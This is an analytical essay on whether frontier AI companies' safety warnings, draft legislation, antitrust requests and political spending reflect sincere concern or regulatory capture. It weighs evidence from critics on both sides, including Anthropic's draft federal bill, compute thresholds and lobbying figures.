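In the AI Impacts survey, university researchers were about as worried as researchers in industry. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's most cited researchers, is not an ally of the AI companies. In October 2026, a headline on the news site Transformer quoted his advice: "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies."

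Some people have given up money, or expected to. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Coxon could be wrong about the danger, but he was well placed to know what his colleagues said when they were not trying to influence a law.

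The best reply is that these people are less independent than they look. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson traces connections between Anthropic's investors and the safety movement in his Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Jaan Tallinn has invested in Anthropic and donates through a fund that supports safety groups. Moskovitz is also an investor, and Coxon once had a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. Erickson concludes that the people who own Anthropic are also funding the calls to regulate it. He discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column.

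The column is not reliable enough to be anyone's only source. For example, it credits Moskovitz with leading Anthropic's first large funding round, which Tallinn led and Moskovitz joined. But the connections it describes are real, and there are closer ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. People who worried about AI before it was profitable gave money to safety groups, and some of them also invested in Anthropic, which promised to be careful. Their worry came first, but they now have a financial reason to want Anthropic to do well, and groups that depend on them may be slow to criticise it. Even so, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have both funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop Anthropic from building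 more powerful models. Donors who wanted only to protect an investment would be unlikely to fund such a group.

### Costs the companies have accepted

Sacks has also asked why companies that want to slow down don't do it. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, takes up the argument that no one needs Washington's permission to go slower. The challenge was fair when Bolt's article appeared on 14 September, but OpenAI stopped training its most capable models about a week later, and Anthropic has since delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

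Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check most of these sacrifices, but one is public. According to AInauten's *Senate Democrats are trying to codify Anthropic's red lines on autonomous weapons*, the Trump administration listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company restricted how military customers could use its models, and Anthropic sued. This shows that the company will fight a powerful customer over a principle. But the principle concerned weapons and mass surveillance, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about whether the company fears losing control of AI.

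Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public has also drawn suspicion. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) describes a senator's complaint about Amodei's "alarmist approach" in the run-up to the sale. A warning that a company's main product could cause a catastrophe would usually put investors off, but it might also attract investors who take it as proof that the product is powerful. Some critics use both ideas, treating a warning as advertising, a delay as theatre and a release as greed, so nothing the company did could count as evidence against the charge that its safety concern is a cover for other aims.

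The companies also disagree about which rules they want. Anthropic supports an AI safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI has objected to it and suggested a requirement more like one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI's own position has changed too. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Altman's critics can reasonably see opportunism in this, but a company with a long-term plan to protect itself with licences would not have argued against them.

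### The bill that Anthropic drafted

Yandle's theory predicts that a company's self-interest will show in the details of the rules it writes for itself, so those rules are better evidence of its motives than its essays are. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Anthropic had described its approach very differently. In a post archived by The Code, Amodei wrote that the company tries hard to propose measures that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Anthropic praised SB 53 for exempting startups. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one.

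Safety advocates were among the harshest critics of Anthropic's draft AI bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Both would make developers hire outside evaluators to look for catastrophic risks, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

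Anthropic's draft would also make a dangerous model difficult to block. The Commerce Department would have to bring its own detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The draft would require the court to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model in use. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* puts the threshold for blocking at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall well short of that.

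Finally, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

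Sacks attacked the same draft for covering too many companies. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he concedes that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. In a later post, translated into Chinese in InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”：Anthropic、OpenAI的AI限速大戏，大家不买账* (2026), he objects that the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Today's strongest models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and even the state laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. The draft also counts all the training a model has ever had, so a startup that added 10²² calculations to an open model built with 10²⁵ would count as owning a frontier model after doing about a thousandth of the work.

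The threshold is low. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, then 10²⁵ calculations cost about $14 million, which many startups can raise. At the same price, 10²⁷ calculations would cost $1.4 billion.

But a law can define frontier models and the companies it regulates separately. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 used the same 10²⁵ threshold but applied only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A condition like that would exempt Sacks's startup however much computing had gone into its model. Without it, Sacks would be right that the law had a serious flaw, one consistent with the charge of commercial motives.

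The two sets of critics describe different kinds of self-interest:

| Feature of the draft | Main objection | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold that counts all past training | May catch startups that adapt open models | Large developers, at the expense of small ones |
| Evaluators certify themselves | Audits become cheap and easy to pass | Every developer covered |
| Government must persuade a court to block a model | Dangerous models stay in use | Developers of the strongest models |
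| Overrides state laws on frontier AI | States cannot set stricter rules | Every developer covered |
| No power to update standards | Rules fall behind the technology | Every developer covered, increasingly |

Only the low threshold would hurt smaller rivals, and the other features would reduce that harm. If audits are cheap and easy to pass, a startup can afford one. A law that requires little of anyone doesn't keep many competitors out, so the draft is poor evidence for the kind of capture Sacks describes. The draft is much better evidence that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from regulators, which is also a form of regulatory capture.

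*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill. Cimino described it as a translation of the June framework for a few congressional offices that left out newer ideas such as pacing. He said the harm threshold came from California law. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials might abuse it. He promised to revise the wording on state laws.

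The worry about abuse is reasonable for a company the government had recently punished. Mowshowitz accepts it but thinks Anthropic gives it too much weight. He argues that courts can take their time weighing harms and benefits when a factory has a faulty machine, but a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and debate it afterwards. He concludes that Anthropic seems to have put its business interests first.

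In his outline of 30 November, Amodei asks for much more than the draft contained, including a government power to block training. Criticism may have prompted the change, or the ideas in the September essay may have taken two months to turn into policy. Anthropic's next draft will be a better test than either essay.

A company can also weaken a law by objecting to it in private. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relays a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. We can't count the report for or against the charge without knowing whether Anthropic wanted the bill to be stronger or weaker.

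### Agreements between competitors

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal restraint of trade, even if both sincerely feared disaster. In his September essay, Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

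Sacks, quoted in Erickson's column, told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended" and accused them of wanting a cartel. He also denied that METR, one of the outside evaluators Amodei suggested, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they support safety talks with a different structure.

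Critics are right to be wary, because a safety agreement and a cartel can look much the same. If Anthropic alone delays a model by six weeks, it falls behind OpenAI. If both delay, neither falls behind and both save money, while customers wait longer for a better model. A frightened company and a greedy one would both prefer to delay together, so a company's request for a joint delay is weak evidence of its motives.

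The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of the companies' aims. An agreement to share safety test results, with officials present and a published record, would be of little use to a cartel, while one that let the companies discuss prices, customers or release dates in private would be far more useful. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill for a narrow antitrust exemption that covers sharing information about threats such as distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Its sponsors say the rules against price-fixing would stay in place. Jordan Mills notes that the bill came two months before Amodei's essay. The bill also would not obviously permit an agreement on pace.

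Gomez's objection applies even without an exemption. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body, and small companies and open-source developers might not be represented on it. Standards that fit the three companies' products could exclude others even if no one intended it.

### Money and influence

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who support AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First was also raising money from other donors. Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates who want lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million that year. Meta set up its own committees to support friendly candidates in state elections.

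The political committee Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. The committee says it wants a single national framework and denies opposing all regulation.

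Brockman's position is hard to interpret. He helped fund a campaign against a sponsor of AI safety rules, but in November 2026 he signed OpenAI's statement that the industry needs shared limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind after the summer's incidents, or he may want federal limits but dislike state ones. Someone who thought the November statement was for show would point first to the earlier donations, and would suspect that OpenAI wants too little regulation.

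Ordinary lobbying shows a similar imbalance. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, compared with $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic. The two younger companies have grown much larger since then. Meta also lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so its total reflects its influence in Washington more than its effort on AI rules.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied industry influence more systematically in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewing 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems the government discusses. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

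The interviews covered only 17 experts and recorded their beliefs about influence, not its actual extent. Still, the experts' main fear is closer to the safety advocates' criticism of Anthropic's draft than to Sacks's. Agenda-setting also gives O'Sullivan's argument some support, since a company that gets officials to talk about superintelligence has influenced policy even if it never asks for a particular rule.

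### Timing and Chinese models

The strongest circumstantial evidence that safety concern is a cover for commercial aims is the timing of the warnings. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading ones were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. A company that charges for its models has good reason to fear competition from free models that are only months behind.

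Anthropic's conduct over open models adds to the suspicion. In July, when the US government was considering restrictions on these models, Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. According to Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic never signed. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick thinks it wanted to forbid everything that makes open models worthwhile. InfoQ notes that Amodei combines his call for pacing with tighter controls on chip exports, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres and action against distillation. All three measures would directly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

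But the warnings are much older than the competition. Amodei was writing about AI accidents in 2016, and OpenAI's leaders called for international oversight of superintelligence in 2023, when Chinese models were no threat to either company. The recent calls also followed the attack on Hugging Face. A company would have spoken up in September 2026 whether it was worried about its agents or its prices, so its motive can't be inferred from the date alone.

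The proposals themselves are a little more evidence about motive. A waiting period in American law would slow Anthropic while Chinese developers caught up, so it would increase Chinese competition unless the United States also kept Chinese models out or denied their makers chips. The export controls therefore fit the charge of commercial motive much better than the waiting period does. They also fit Amodei's stated reason, that a slowdown is safe only if authoritarian states can't use it to overtake.

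Open models create real safety problems as well. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall takes their popularity as a sign of how little a developer's own safeguards can achieve, and Hedlin writes that users can often remove the safeguards easily. The same model can threaten Anthropic's revenue and endanger the public. Anyone deciding whether to restrict it needs evidence about the danger, preferably from a source other than Anthropic.

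### The interests behind acceleration

Most of the prominent people who say that safety concern serves commercial interests also have money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, which would be worth less if regulation slowed them or made them pay for audits. Gomez competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers. Meta was giving its models away when LeCun defended open source, and Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells chips to nearly everyone who runs such models. Sacks is a venture capitalist. The New York Times reported in 2025 that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while advising the president, and Sacks replied that he had followed the government's ethics rules.

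All of these people are bootleggers by the standard that Andreessen applied to researchers with grants. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* asks for "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei because he has so much invested in the AI race, and the same skepticism is fair toward anyone who profits from a faster race. Their financial interests don't refute their arguments. Andreessen's point that delay can cause deaths is no less sound because he stands to profit, and Sacks's arithmetic about fixed costs is correct whatever he owns.

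Reassurances about AI deserve as much skepticism as a company's warnings about it. When Sacks tells CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic", listeners should ask what he has seen of the systems. He has not published tests showing that people can control the strongest internal models, and the staff who work with those models are divided.

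People who work at the laboratories usually have a financial incentive to go faster, because many own shares that will be worth more if their company releases better models sooner. A slowdown would raise the value of those shares only if it held back rivals more than it hurt the company. Employees who want their own laboratory to stop training new models, whatever its rivals do, would probably be poorer if it did.
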